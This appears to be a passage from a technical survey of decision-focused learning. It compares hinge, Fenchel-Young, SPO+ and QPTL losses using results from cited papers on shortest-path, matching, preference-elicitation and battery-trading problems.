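This is the structured hinge loss, with twice the forecast profit as the score and the regret as the loss L.

The usual smoothed alternative is a Fenchel-Young loss. *Structured Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Decision-Making* (2025) reports that these losses have become the main approach to supervised training of such planners because they keep the learning problem convex and tractable. They need only the best decision z*, whereas SPO+ also needs the true costs, so SPO+ has more information in any comparison of the two. In IRL, the learner sees decisions but not the costs behind them, so SPO+ isn't available in this form, and a hinge loss has to count wrong parts instead.

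A comparison on real roads appears in *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization*. Li, Wu and Mao took travel times between 45 districts of Los Angeles and computed the shortest path for each observation. The learner had to predict the paths from the weather and other conditions. The table gives results for two years of data:

| Loss | Edges that differ from the best path | Extra travel time (%) | Computing time (seconds) |
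| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smoothed Fenchel-Young | 1.89 | 0.84 | 11 |
| Maximum optimality margin | 4.64 | 3.26 | 1,218 |
| Suboptimality | 7.17 | 30.41 | 256 |

The smoothed loss performed much better than the hinge losses it was compared with, but those were weak versions of the hinge loss. The suboptimality loss is the perceptron's loss, which has no margin, so zero weights minimise it. In the paper's artificial tests, its solutions often shrank towards zero. Maximum optimality margin does require a margin, but for each unused edge instead of each rival path. Maximum margin planning would have been a fairer comparison. The running times reflect differences between solvers as well as losses, because the smoothed method took gradient steps while the others solved one large constrained problem, even though a hinge loss can also be minimised with subgradient steps.

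*A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) compares SPO+ with QPTL, a method that adds a quadratic penalty so that the planner's decision changes smoothly with the forecast. Its experiments include a matching problem where several items can share a partner. On three randomly generated datasets, QPTL sometimes equalled or slightly beat the best final regret but took much longer to get there. The paper's own method reached low regret well before SPO+ or QPTL. QPTL differentiates through the smoothed planner instead of using a convex Fenchel-Young loss, so its slowness is weak evidence about the speed of Fenchel-Young training.

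*Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026) uses shortest-path and matching problems to compare SPO+ with planners with random noise, but it trains the noisy planners on regret. Regret is not convex in the forecast even after smoothing, so any difference in their results could come from the training objective or from the noise.

Sometimes the data make likelihood training easy. In *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025), a person compares two solutions and says which is better. The model gives each solution a probability proportional to its exponentiated score, so the partition function has only two terms. If Δ is the preferred solution's feature counts minus the other's, each update adds a multiple of

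Δ / (1 + exp(w · Δ))

to the weights. The factor multiplying Δ is 0.5 when the two solutions tie and 0.12 when the preferred one leads by 2. No sum over all possible solutions is necessary, however many there are.

A training loss of zero may not guarantee good decisions if the planner later receives different scores from those used in training. In an example from *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*, a battery operator can buy electricity at 5 in one period and sell it at 10 in the next, for a profit of 1 after trading costs of 4. A forecast of 7 and 14 leads to the same trade and has an SPO+ loss of zero. But if the operator caps forecasts at 10 before planning, the predicted price difference shrinks to 3, which doesn't cover the trading costs, so the battery stays idle and the operator earns nothing. The paper therefore also studies training on the capped forecasts, so that the loss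 and the planner use the same numbers.
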